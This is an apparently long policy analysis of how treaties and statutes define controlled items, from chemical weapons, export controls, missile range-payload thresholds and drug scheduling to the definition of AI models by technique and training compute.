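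The general purpose criterion requires evidence connecting a chemical to a person with a forbidden purpose, as a recent accusation against Russia shows. Alexei Navalny survived his poisoning in 2020 but died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, in samples from his body, and said they were reporting Russia to the OPCW for violating the Convention (Lawless, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*). The schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but the governments did not need epibatidine to be listed. Laboratory tests could not connect it to a person with a forbidden purpose, so the governments argued that Russia had "the means, motive and opportunity". Russia called the accusation "a Western propaganda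 hoax" (Reuters, *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin*, 2026).

### Catch-all export controls

An exporter has a harder problem than a holder, because the purpose that matters is the customer's. Most export controls rely on lists of goods. Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) requires a licence (called an authorisation) to export any item in a long technical annex of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. A weapons programme can often manage with equipment slightly below the listed specifications, so Article 4 adds a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items intended for a forbidden use.

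Article 4 applies to three kinds of use: use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; and use as parts for military goods previously exported without permission. The exporter's duty depends on what it knows.

| What the exporter knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The authorities have told it that the items are or may be intended for such a use | It needs an authorisation |
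| It is aware of such a use from its own information | It must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs one |
| It has grounds to suspect such a use | It needs one only if its own country has chosen to require it |

A company that exports an ordinary pump needs a licence only if it learns, or an official tells it, something about the buyer that makes one necessary, so it does not have to guess whether the pump belongs to a controlled class. A manufacturer can sell the same model to a hundred dairies without a licence and need one for another customer. A structural definition could not separate these customers, because they all want the same pump.

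The weakness is that coverage depends on what exporters and officials find out. The buyer has the best evidence, but may lie or order through a front company. A duty that depends on awareness also gives an exporter a reason not to ask. The suspicion rule reduces that incentive, but each member state decides whether to adopt it, so a sale that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another. Paperwork helps a little, because companies that request an authorisation must give full details of the end user and end use, and exporters must keep records for five years, according to *Dual-use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex.

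Article 5 of the regulation applies a similar rule to unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need an authorisation, the European Commission publishes a description of the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. This works something like a list, so exporters can look up what they previously had to find out about each customer. It is probably rare, because every member state must agree.

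### The manufacturer's purpose

Many rules, particularly those for equipment, define an item by the purpose it was designed for, because that purpose usually leaves records and, unlike a customer's plans, can't change after delivery. The Chemical Weapons Convention switches to this test for hardware, counting munitions and devices as chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. The EU's AI Act also classifies some systems by the purpose their provider intends.

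Few things have only one possible use, so drafters must decide how exclusively an item must be designed for the prohibited use. The Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment "designed to use" biological agents for hostile purposes. When Switzerland ratified it, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment that meant, arguing that hardly any equipment was used only for biological warfare. The United States objected, saying that the clause covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them to be capable of the prohibited use. The Red Cross (ICRC) overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* comments that few weapons or other items would meet these criteria.

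The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of 35 states that coordinate their controls on missile exports, uses different phrases for different degrees of exclusivity. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines them as follows.

| Phrase | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed | Unique properties for a set purpose, and no other function or use | A machine that can make one type of missile component and nothing else |
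| Designed or modified | Properties that make the item fit for a particular application, though it may have others | A titanium-coated pump for a missile, which could also move corrosive liquids in a factory |
| Usable in, or capable of | Suitability for the purpose, whatever the maker intended | Any memory circuit built to military specifications, since it would work in a guidance system |

Phrases further down the table cover more goods and require less evidence about design. The last phrase tests performance rather than design. A single civilian use is enough to take a product outside the narrowest phrase, so that phrase is easy to apply, but a manufacturer can also easily avoid it by finding such a use.

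### "Specially designed" in American export rules

American law uses the same phrase much more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains a list of controlled goods. A military aircraft has too many parts to list individually, so one entry covers parts "specially designed" for military aircraft. Since October 2013, BIS has defined the term through a two-stage procedure that officials call "catch and release".

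One of the two ways an item can count as specially designed is to have properties, as a result of its development, that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the relevant entry. BIS gives the example of an entry for devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener is not specially designed for that entry, even though somebody could wire one to a charge, because its short range and simple encoding are not what a detonator normally needs. A device with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify.

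The other way is far wider. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item. On its own it would control the screws in a fighter jet, but six releases narrow it. In the table, an "ordinary product" is one that is on no control list or that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control.

| Release | The part is not "specially designed" if |
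|---|---|
| Official ruling | The government has already placed it in an entry that does not use the term, or in no entry |
| Minor hardware | It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder |
| Ordinary production | It matches a part of an ordinary product that is or was in production |
| Mixed development | Its developer knew it would go into both controlled and ordinary products |
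| General purpose | Its developer had no particular product or type of product in mind |
| Ordinary development | Its developer meant it only for ordinary products, at least some of them on no list |

BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a company that already makes a fuel pump for a lightly controlled aircraft and adapts it for a military one. The adapted pump is for use in a listed aircraft, so the definition covers it unless a release applies. The ordinary production release applies if the company changed only the pump's shape to fit the available space. If the company also used stronger materials so that the pump could work at a higher pressure, that release does not apply, and the company would have to look for another.

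The definition of "specially designed" depends only partly on design purpose. Under the ordinary production release, the reason for developing a part does not matter. A valve developed for a bomber stops being "specially designed" once an identical valve is in production for a pickup truck. A part with many uses can therefore leave the class over time, whereas it would stay controlled permanently under a pure test of design purpose.

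The last three releases do depend on the developer's intent, and BIS accepts only documents from the time of development as evidence of it, such as early design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. The part's first use and later sales are irrelevant. A company without such papers cannot use these releases, even if its engineers remember what they intended. Two firms could make identical new parts and face different controls because only one kept its files. This seems harsh, but a rule that accepted recollections would be easy to abuse, because the company holds nearly all the evidence and benefits from a release.

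Developers also cannot rely on wilful ignorance, at least for weapons. The parallel definition for arms exports appears in eCFR's *Specially designed*, a page of the official online code of federal regulations. It treats a developer as knowing about a use if the developer was aware of a high probability of that use and deliberately avoided the facts.

Some companies expected the definition to cover too much. ION, which makes equipment for seismic surveys, objected that the 2012 draft would tighten controls on goods already listed and on industry overall. Another commenter wanted BIS to rely less on design intent and more on the characteristics that give an item its military function, which BIS had partly done in the "peculiarly responsible" test. The final procedure is fairly predictable for a company with good records, but the company may have to apply the definition to one part up to three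 times, once under the arms rules and twice under the Commerce Department's. If the part is still caught, the company can ask for an official release, which the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State must all approve.

### "Especially designed or prepared" in nuclear supply

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses a similar phrase for nuclear trade. States may not supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) to a country without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors will safeguard the material. The treaty does not list the equipment, but groups of supplier states later did so in "trigger lists", so called because exporting a listed item triggers the demand for safeguards. The lists give, for example, the dimensions and materials of rotor tubes for gas centrifuges.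 An exporter can compare a tube with the description but may still have to decide what the tube was made for.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had relied heavily on dual-use goods that no trigger list covered. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a separate list of such goods, with entries defined largely by measurable properties.

A later Iraqi purchase shows the advantage of defining items by measurable properties. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, while experts at the US Energy Department thought they were bodies for small artillery rockets. These skilled analysts disagreed even with access to the tubes and to secret intelligence. The team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The dispute did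 not affect whether a supplier needed a licence, because the dual-use list covers aluminium tubes over 75 mm in diameter above a certain strength, and these were 81 mm wide and strong enough.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its 41 participating states agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the new controls were meant to require licences for those sales.

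The definition of intrusion software combined design with performance. The software had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The control covered systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing intrusion software. It did not cover the intrusion software itself, because otherwise anyone who took an infected phone across a border might have counted as an exporter.

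Security researchers complained that this definition described their daily work. To show that a flaw in a program is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get past the program's defences. The researcher then sends the exploit, with an explanation, to the company, possibly abroad, that can fix the flaw. Firms that test their clients' networks use similar tools to break in with permission. A researcher's exploit can be identical to a spy's, so the definition covered both.

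In 2015 BIS proposed rules to put the control into American law and received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report or fix a vulnerability, or to respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the controlled software to tools for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software, and excluded certain tools for software updates. The United States published its own version of the control in 2021.

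The members fixed the design-based definition by adding exemptions, and the main ones depend on why the holder is sending the information. They allow the researcher's email to a software company, but they bring back the usual difficulty with purpose, because an official who intercepts the same exploit has to find out who will receive it and what they will do with it. Defining items by design purpose worked better for aircraft parts, whose shape and performance often reveal what they are for.

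### The missile range and payload line

The best-known performance threshold in export control comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its strictest category, Category I, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. These two numbers are a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon. The founding states chose 500 kg in 1987 because it was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km because that distance would matter strategically in a small region.

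Category I exports face a "strong presumption of denial" (*MTCR Handbook*), and members may not export production facilities for Category I systems at all. Category II includes other rockets and drones that can fly 300 km, whatever their payload. Members have more flexibility over these exports, according to a newer handbook (MTCR 2017).

A missile does not have one range and one payload, because a lighter warhead lets it fly further. The physics is simple if one ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the pull of gravity while the engine burns. A rocket's final speed *v* depends on its exhaust speed *u* and on how much of its starting mass is fuel:

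*v* = *u* × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

At the best launch angle, it then travels about *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. An imaginary missile might have an empty weight of 1,000 kg, 2,000 kg of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,250 metres per second.

| Payload | Mass with fuel ÷ mass without | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
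| 1,000 kg | 2.00 | 1,560 m/s | about 250 km |
| 500 kg | 2.33 | 1,906 m/s | about 370 km |
| 300 kg | 2.54 | 2,096 m/s | about 450 km |

A seller could advertise this missile as carrying 1,000 kg for 250 km, which is below the range threshold, or 300 kg for 450 km, which is below the payload threshold. With a 500 kg payload it meets both thresholds, so it belongs in Category I. The MTCR annex therefore directs governments to consider the trade-off between range and payload when they review an export. In the 1980s, Iraqi engineers made this trade with Soviet Scud missiles, which had a range of about 300 km. They roughly halved the weight of the warhead and added fuel, which about doubled the range.

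The annex also prevents manufacturers from lowering a system's official range by restricting how it operates. Governments must assume full tanks, no wind and the trajectory or flight profile that gives the greatest distance. They must ignore operational restrictions and the reach of any radio link, so a drone with fuel for 1,000 km has a range of 1,000 km even if its operator loses contact after 150 km. Range is measured one way. A surveillance drone that normally flies 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of 400 km, since someone using it as a weapon would not need it to return.

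The manufacturer has the best evidence of a missile's performance, in the form of engineering data and test results, but foreign governments can also track test flights by radar and estimate performance from the missile's size and engine. This gives rules based on performance a large advantage over rules based on purpose, for which outsiders rarely have comparable evidence. A manufacturer can also calculate a missile's performance before building it.

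Manufacturers who can predict how a product will be classified can design it to fall just under the limits. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 km and a 480 kg warhead, just under the limits of 300 km and 500 kg, while the Russian army's own version flies up to about 500 km. This is closer to enriching reactor fuel to 19.75% to stay under the 20% limit than to removing the pictures from a zombie knife, which leaves the knife just as dangerous. The missile limits did reduce what foreign buyers could get, although a missile with a range of 280 km is barely less dangerous than one with a range of 300 km.

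An item with many uses stays in the class because its use is irrelevant. The annex includes rockets that launch satellites, sounding rockets for research, and target drones. This breadth is largely deliberate, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually deliver a warhead too. The case for covering large surveillance drones is weaker because, although they easily exceed both limits, they are slow and comparatively easy to shoot down. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km per hour as if they were in Category II, without waiting for the other members to agree. It could do so because the MTCR is an informal arrangement with no legally binding provisions and no common compliance procedure, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, points out. Members can therefore agree on a drone's range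 and still treat it differently.

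## Definition by effect on people

Laws on poisons and drugs often define an item by what it does to the body, whereas range and payload describe what a missile can do in flight, regardless of its effect on people. A definition by effect can cover a new substance whatever its structure or its maker's intent, but no one can apply it until someone has found out what the substance does.

### Effects in tests and effects in events

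A substance's effect on people can mean what it is able to do to them or what it has already done. If an unfamiliar white powder turns up in a city, a laboratory might show that it can stop a person's breathing, or a coroner might find that it has already killed several people this way. Either effect can be large when the other is small. A powerful opioid that never leaves a freezer has harmed nobody, while alcohol, which is weak by weight, kills a great many people because so many drink it.

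The quickest test is usually a receptor assay. For a suspected opioid, technicians take cells that carry the mu-opioid receptor, add the substance at several concentrations and measure how strongly the receptor responds. Measuring whether the substance attaches is not enough, because naloxone attaches firmly and blocks the receptor. The assay yields two numbers: the maximum response, as a percentage of a standard opioid's, and the concentration that produces half of that maximum. In the simplest model, the response at any concentration is

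response = maximum × concentration ÷ (half-maximum concentration + concentration)

The table applies this formula to two imaginary substances, with concentrations in nanomoles per litre (nM).

| Concentration | Substance A (maximum 100%, half-maximum at 10 nM) | Substance B (maximum 20%, half-maximum at 1 nM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nM | 9% | 10% |
| 10 nM | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000 nM | 99% | 20% |

B is slightly stronger than A at the lowest concentration and far weaker at the highest. Both activate the receptor, so a law covering every substance that activates it would cover both. A law meant only for dangerous opioids would need a cut-off, which the assay does not provide.

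Cells in a dish also lack a liver and a blood-brain barrier. Loperamide, a common diarrhoea remedy, activates the mu-opioid receptor, but very little of it reaches the brain at normal doses. Animal studies can distinguish such a drug from one that acts on the brain. In one design, researchers train rats to press one lever after an injection of morphine and another after salt water, then inject the new substance and see which lever the rats choose. In another, rats press a lever to dose themselves, and researchers count how many presses they will make for one dose. These studies take longer than an assay, and their results may not hold for humans. Federal drug investigators told GAO that no definitive test of psychoactive effect exists for new substances of this kind, because ethical rules prohibit testing them on humans, so experts have to extrapolate.

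Evidence of effects that have already happened comes from calls to poison centres, hospital admissions, post-mortem tests and drugs that police seize. These records involve real doses in people, but they are incomplete. GAO reports that coroners differ in which substances they look for, and that forensic laboratories do not analyse about 30% of the drugs submitted to them. Finding a drug in a body also does not prove that it caused the death. In the second half of 2018, laboratories detected fentanyl analogues in almost 20% of opioid-related deaths in 28 states and the District of Columbia, but some of those people may have died from another drug they had taken.

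### Toxic chemicals and riot control agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by the effects it can have. The definition in the OPCW's text covers any chemical that "can cause" death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, even if it has never hurt anyone. The harm must come from chemical action, so the explosive in an ordinary artillery shell does not count when it kills by blast. A chemical's origin and method of production make no difference.

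The definition is very broad because it does not mention dose. Fentanyl and caffeine are both toxic chemicals under the treaty, although about 2 milligrams of fentanyl can kill a person and the equivalent for caffeine is about 10 grams, roughly the amount in a hundred cups of coffee. Chlorine is also a toxic chemical under the treaty. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it among the choking agents, which make the air sacs in the lungs fill with fluid until the victim effectively drowns.

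Many medicines also meet the definition of a toxic chemical. Anaesthetists use drugs to incapacitate people temporarily, and an overdose of insulin can be fatal. Chlormethine, a nitrogen mustard in Schedule 1, is also used to treat a cancer that affects the skin. A ban on every toxic chemical would therefore stop hospitals and waterworks from using chemicals they need. The general purpose criterion prevents this by adding a condition about purpose, which excludes most of the legitimate uses that the broad definition by effect would otherwise cover.

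Including temporary incapacitation alongside death also avoids an argument about how dangerous a "knockout" gas is. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. They meant to make everyone inside unconscious, but more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. A dose that puts one person to sleep can kill another who is smaller, weaker or closer to the vent. The Convention does not name these drugs, but OPCW explains that the general purpose criterion applies to them if they meet the definition of a toxic chemical. Whether police could use them for law enforcement remained in dispute, and in 2021 the member states decided that spraying them as aerosols was inconsistent with that purpose.

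A riot control agent, such as tear gas or pepper spray, has a narrower definition. It must not be listed in the schedules, it must be able to rapidly produce "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" in humans, and those effects must disappear within a short time after exposure ends. The treaty gives no figures for "rapidly" or "a short time". Read literally, the definition covers the vapour from a chopped onion. The effects also depend on the dose, so tear gas that clears a street may injure people's lungs in a closed room.

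States may use riot control agents for domestic policing, though not as a method of warfare, and must declare which types they have. A government might therefore want its chemical to count as a riot control agent, whereas nobody gains from having a chemical classed as toxic. The definition limits this temptation by excluding every chemical in the schedules, so no government can describe sarin as a riot control agent, however small the dose.

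### Similar abuse and similar ill effects

International drug law lists substances according to their effects. Under the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a 1961 United Nations (UN) treaty, the World Health Organization (WHO) considers whether a substance is liable to abuse similar to that of drugs already in Schedule I or II and has similar ill effects. If so, or if the substance is convertible into such a drug, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs may add it to one of those schedules on WHO's recommendation. An earlier UN draft was slightly broader, covering substances that "may be" liable to similar abuse.

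The comparison with listed drugs makes the test easier to apply, because experts only need to decide whether a new painkiller is similar enough to morphine, without having to define abuse. They can also consider a drug's benefits. The strictest controls, in Schedule IV, are for drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and ill effects, where "substantial therapeutic advantages" do not offset the danger.

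A second treaty, the 1971 *Convention on psychotropic substances*, covers drugs such as hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives. It combines evidence from tests with evidence from events. WHO must find that a substance can produce dependence along with certain effects on the nervous system, or that it can lead to abuse and ill effects similar to those of a listed substance. WHO must also find enough evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that makes it a public health and social problem. A substance that exists only in laboratories but would be addictive if anyone took it meets the requirement on effects, but may fail the requirement on actual or likely abuse.

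Under both treaties, WHO and the Commission make the uncertain judgments about a drug's effects, and everyone else can consult the resulting list. A pharmacist does not need to run an assay to find out whether a drug is controlled. The drawback is that a new drug stays outside the treaty until the experts have assessed it and the Commission has voted.

### The eight-factor analysis

American law similarly uses effects to decide which substances to list. Before DEA can permanently add a substance to the schedules by regulation, it must generally consider eight factors set out in the statute, which govinfo publishes in *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The table lists these factors and adds the main kind of evidence for each.

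| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Tests and events |
| Pharmacological effect, if known | Tests |
| Current scientific knowledge of the substance | Chemistry and tests |
| History and current pattern of abuse | Events |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Events |
| Risk to public health | Tests and events |
| Likelihood of psychological or physical dependence | Tests and events |
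| Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | Chemistry |

The statute sets no weights for the factors and no threshold for control. Officials therefore have to use their judgement when, for example, a substance has alarming assay results but no known users, or thousands of users but hardly any assay results. HHS, the federal health department, makes the scientific and medical evaluation, which binds DEA on those matters. If HHS recommends against controlling a substance, DEA cannot control it.

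The process is slow even for close relatives of a well-understood drug. HHS had evaluated 15 fentanyl-related substances by March 2021, and each evaluation took about nine months or more.

In an emergency, DEA can list a substance for up to two years, with a possible third, after considering only three of the factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. This shorter test relies mainly on what has already happened, so DEA often has to wait for people to be hurt before using it. When DEA listed fentanyl analogues one by one, its evidence included overdose deaths. DEA officials told GAO that harm can be difficult to document when few laboratories can detect a drug or there is little information about overdoses.

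Emergency listings can also be mistaken. In September 2002 DEA temporarily put the substance TFMPP in Schedule I, then removed it in March 2004 because HHS, after a full evaluation, did not recommend control. Testing effects can also correct structural definitions. In *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2019), DEA proposed removing 6β-naltrexol, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, from the schedules. It had been controlled because chemists can derive it from opium alkaloids.

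### The proposal to control mu-opioid agonists

U.S. Congress' *Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019* (2019), a bill that Representatives David Roe and Thomas Suozzi introduced that May, would have applied a definition by effect without waiting for officials to list each substance. It would have put a substance in Schedule I if it activated the mu-opioid receptor "to result in analgesia, euphoria, addiction, or respiratory depression".

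The best argument for the bill is the nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that spread through the illegal market from about 2019. Some are more potent than fentanyl, but the structural class of fentanyl-related substances covers none of them because they have a different core. DEA has had to list them separately. The bill would have covered every nitazene that activates the receptor, along with opioids from undiscovered families that do the same. It would also have left out the relatives of fentanyl that the structural class includes even though they do not activate the receptor.

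On its own, the definition would have put morphine, methadone and most other opioid painkillers in Schedule I, where doctors could not prescribe them. It would also have included loperamide, which Americans buy without a prescription, and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The bill therefore exempted medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and substances already in another schedule. It also exempted substances in clinical trials and in laboratory studies by qualified scientists, but only for that research. The research exemption was more generous than the later rules for fentanyl-related substances, and it would have made it easier to find out which substances belonged in the class.

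The exemptions would not have protected every useful medicine. Tianeptine, an antidepressant that doctors prescribe in France and several other countries, activates the mu-opioid receptor and was neither approved nor scheduled in the United States in 2019. Some Americans were already abusing it, so covering it may have been an advantage. Read literally, the bill would also have covered endorphins, the body's own painkillers, and any material containing them. No prosecutor would have charged people for the endorphins in their own bodies, but the example shows that a definition by effect can cover substances its drafters did not have in mind.

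Predictability was a bigger problem. The bill specified no assay or minimum response, so substance B in the earlier table might or might not have counted. It was also unclear whether activating the receptor in a dish would be enough without evidence of pain relief or some other effect in the body. The Attorney General would have had 180 days to update Schedule I, but a new opioid would have belonged in it from the day somebody made it, even if nobody had tested it. The bill died in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan.

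Federal agencies disagreed about whether to define drugs by their effects. DEA wanted to know whether a substance was controlled without testing it, while HHS officials told GAO that including drug activity in the fentanyl definition would reduce the need to remove harmless substances later. Congress had already combined structure and effect for synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis. A 2012 law covers a substance if it belongs to one of five structural families and also activates a cannabinoid receptor. Requiring both excludes inactive members of those families, but it also misses active drugs from other families, and substances still have to be tested.

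Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is broader than any of these. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control. It mainly prohibits making and supplying the substances it covers, and possession is generally legal outside prison.

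### The Federal Analogue Act

The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 combines structure, effect and purpose. Congress passed it to deal with "designer drugs", which chemists altered slightly so that they matched no entry in the schedules. The Act does not apply to approved medicines or to substances that are already scheduled. The statutory text, as the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw quotes it, has three parts:

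- a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug
- for a particular person, a claim or intention that the substance has such an effect

An analogue counts as a Schedule I drug only to the extent that somebody intends it for human consumption. The structural part of the test concerns the molecule, the actual effect concerns the body, and claims and intentions concern the person who has the substance.

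Congress put "or" before the last part of the definition, which left it unclear how the parts fit together. GAO describes the test as requiring similar structure and a similar actual, represented or intended effect. Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) describes it as requiring either similar structure or similar effect. A federal court in Colorado observed in 1992 that, if similar effect alone were enough, alcohol and caffeine could become controlled substances. The government has accepted in the Supreme Court that it must prove both structure and effect, and the Court assumed this without deciding it.

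Suppose a chemist alters one group of atoms on a Schedule I stimulant and calls the result Q, which no schedule lists. A dealer sells Q in packets labelled "plant food, not for human consumption", but tells shopkeepers that customers will find it much like cocaine. At trial, the prosecution would need a chemist to testify that Q's structure resembles the scheduled drug's, and the defence could call another to emphasise the altered group. A pharmacologist might use assays and rat studies to argue that Q has a similar effect. The dealer's remark to the shopkeepers is evidence that the dealer represented Q as having such an effect. It also undermines the label, because it suggests the dealer expected customers to take Q themselves.

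The result can change with the holder and the molecule. The table also includes Z, an inert relative of Q, and W, a stimulant with the same effect as Q but an unrelated structure. Its entries apply if the law requires both structure and effect.

| Situation | Similar structure | Similar effect, actual, claimed or intended | Meant for people to consume | Treated as Schedule I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
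| Dealer sells Q as a party drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory keeps Q to calibrate instruments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dealer sells Z as "much like cocaine" | Yes | Yes, by the dealer's claim | Yes | Yes |
| Dealer sells Z without claiming or intending such an effect | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dealer sells W as a party drug | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The laboratory and the dealer have the same chemical, but only the dealer's supply counts as a Schedule I drug. This protects legitimate users well. However, a chemist who finds a new structure with the old effect escapes the Act entirely, which is a serious gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, some synthetic drugs may also fall outside the Act because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several classes of drug.

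### Expert witnesses and inconsistent juries

Prosecutors find the test expensive and unreliable. Officials from several federal prosecutors' offices and drug task forces told GAO that analogue trials turn into a "battle of the experts", in which jurors have to choose between competing technical accounts of a molecule and its effects. In one set of three cases, the same substance was found to be an analogue in two but not in the third. Some prosecutors avoid the Act when they can by charging a scheduled drug found in the same mixture. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 reported fentanyl analogue cases included another Schedule I drug, and the proportion was almost the same in 2020. These figures are consistent with the prosecutors' account but don't prove it, because dealers often mix drugs and many of the analogues were already scheduled by name.

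Defence lawyers also complain about unpredictability. In its brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that courts used markedly different tests for structural similarity and that scientists had not agreed on one. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the structural part of the Act. The fentanyl class and entry 1.A(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention specify which changes to a molecule are covered, whereas "substantially similar" leaves a jury to decide.

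However, the civil rights and criminal justice groups that object to the fentanyl class want to keep the requirement to prove an effect. They told GAO that without it, courts could convict people over substances that are inert or that reverse an overdose. Federal public defenders added that a class-wide ban was unnecessary because harmful fentanyl analogues were already illegal under the Act. The groups' argument for requiring an effect is strong for someone who has an inert substance and has made no claims about it. It is weaker for the dealer who sells Z as "much like cocaine", because the Act accepts a claimed effect in place of a real one, even if the dealer has deceived customers without selling them a dangerous drug.

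### What a defendant has to know

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) settled what a person must know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. McFadden compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogues of certain controlled drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict only if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effects and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

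The Supreme Court held that this instruction was incomplete. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled. They can do this by showing that the defendant knew the law controlled it as a scheduled drug or an analogue, even if the defendant did not know which substance it was. Or they can show that the defendant knew what the substance was and which features make it an analogue, even if the defendant did not know that the Act exists. They can use indirect evidence, such as the defendant's attempts to hide the business or evade the police. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

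Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a substance's identity should be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take recreationally, and challenged readers to say which one is controlled. (It is hydrocodone.)

McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew the features that made his products analogues. The Court replied that the statute was clear about what prosecutors had to prove, and that requiring knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness. That requirement protects a courier who doesn't know what is in a package, but it gives much less protection to a chemist who knows a new molecule's structure and effects and cannot tell whether a jury would find them "substantially similar" to those of a scheduled drug.

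## Defining AI models by architecture and training compute

A chemist with a new stimulant may have to wait for a jury to learn whether the Federal Analogue Act covers it. AI developers would face similar uncertainty under a rule that depended on what a model could do once trained. But before training starts, developers know which techniques they will use and roughly how much computation they will need. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have tried to define AI by both, and current laws on the largest models mostly define them by computation.

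### Lists of techniques

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by how developers build it. Software counted as AI if it used a technique listed in an annex and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge (such as expert systems, which apply rules that people have written), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The draft would have let the Commission update the annex without a new law.

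The statistical methods alone made the list very broad, because they include fitting a straight line to sales figures. Among other changes, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the draft, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The final Act, published in July 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and it has no list of techniques.

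A narrower list could name particular architectures, the patterns of calculations that connect a model's parameters. Such a rule would be precise, because an engineer can identify a model's architecture from its code, but it could go out of date within months. If a 2016 treaty had restricted large recurrent neural networks, then the standard design for processing language, it would not have covered models built on the transformer, a different design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that almost every large language model has since used.

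Chemists can define a family of nerve agents by its core because molecules without that core usually behave differently. Nobody knows of an equivalent structural feature that a dangerous AI model must have. Developers also have commercial reasons to change their methods, even when they aren't trying to avoid a rule. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2.

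A rule that names a technique gives developers a reason to switch to another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that the definition doesn't cover. Their definition of AI names no techniques, but they concede that it may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers.

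### A whitelist of training methods

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty reverses the usual technique list by naming the methods developers may use. A technical body would maintain this whitelist, and any training run above a certain size could use only listed methods. "Methods" include architectures, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data, but not prompting, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before a run began.

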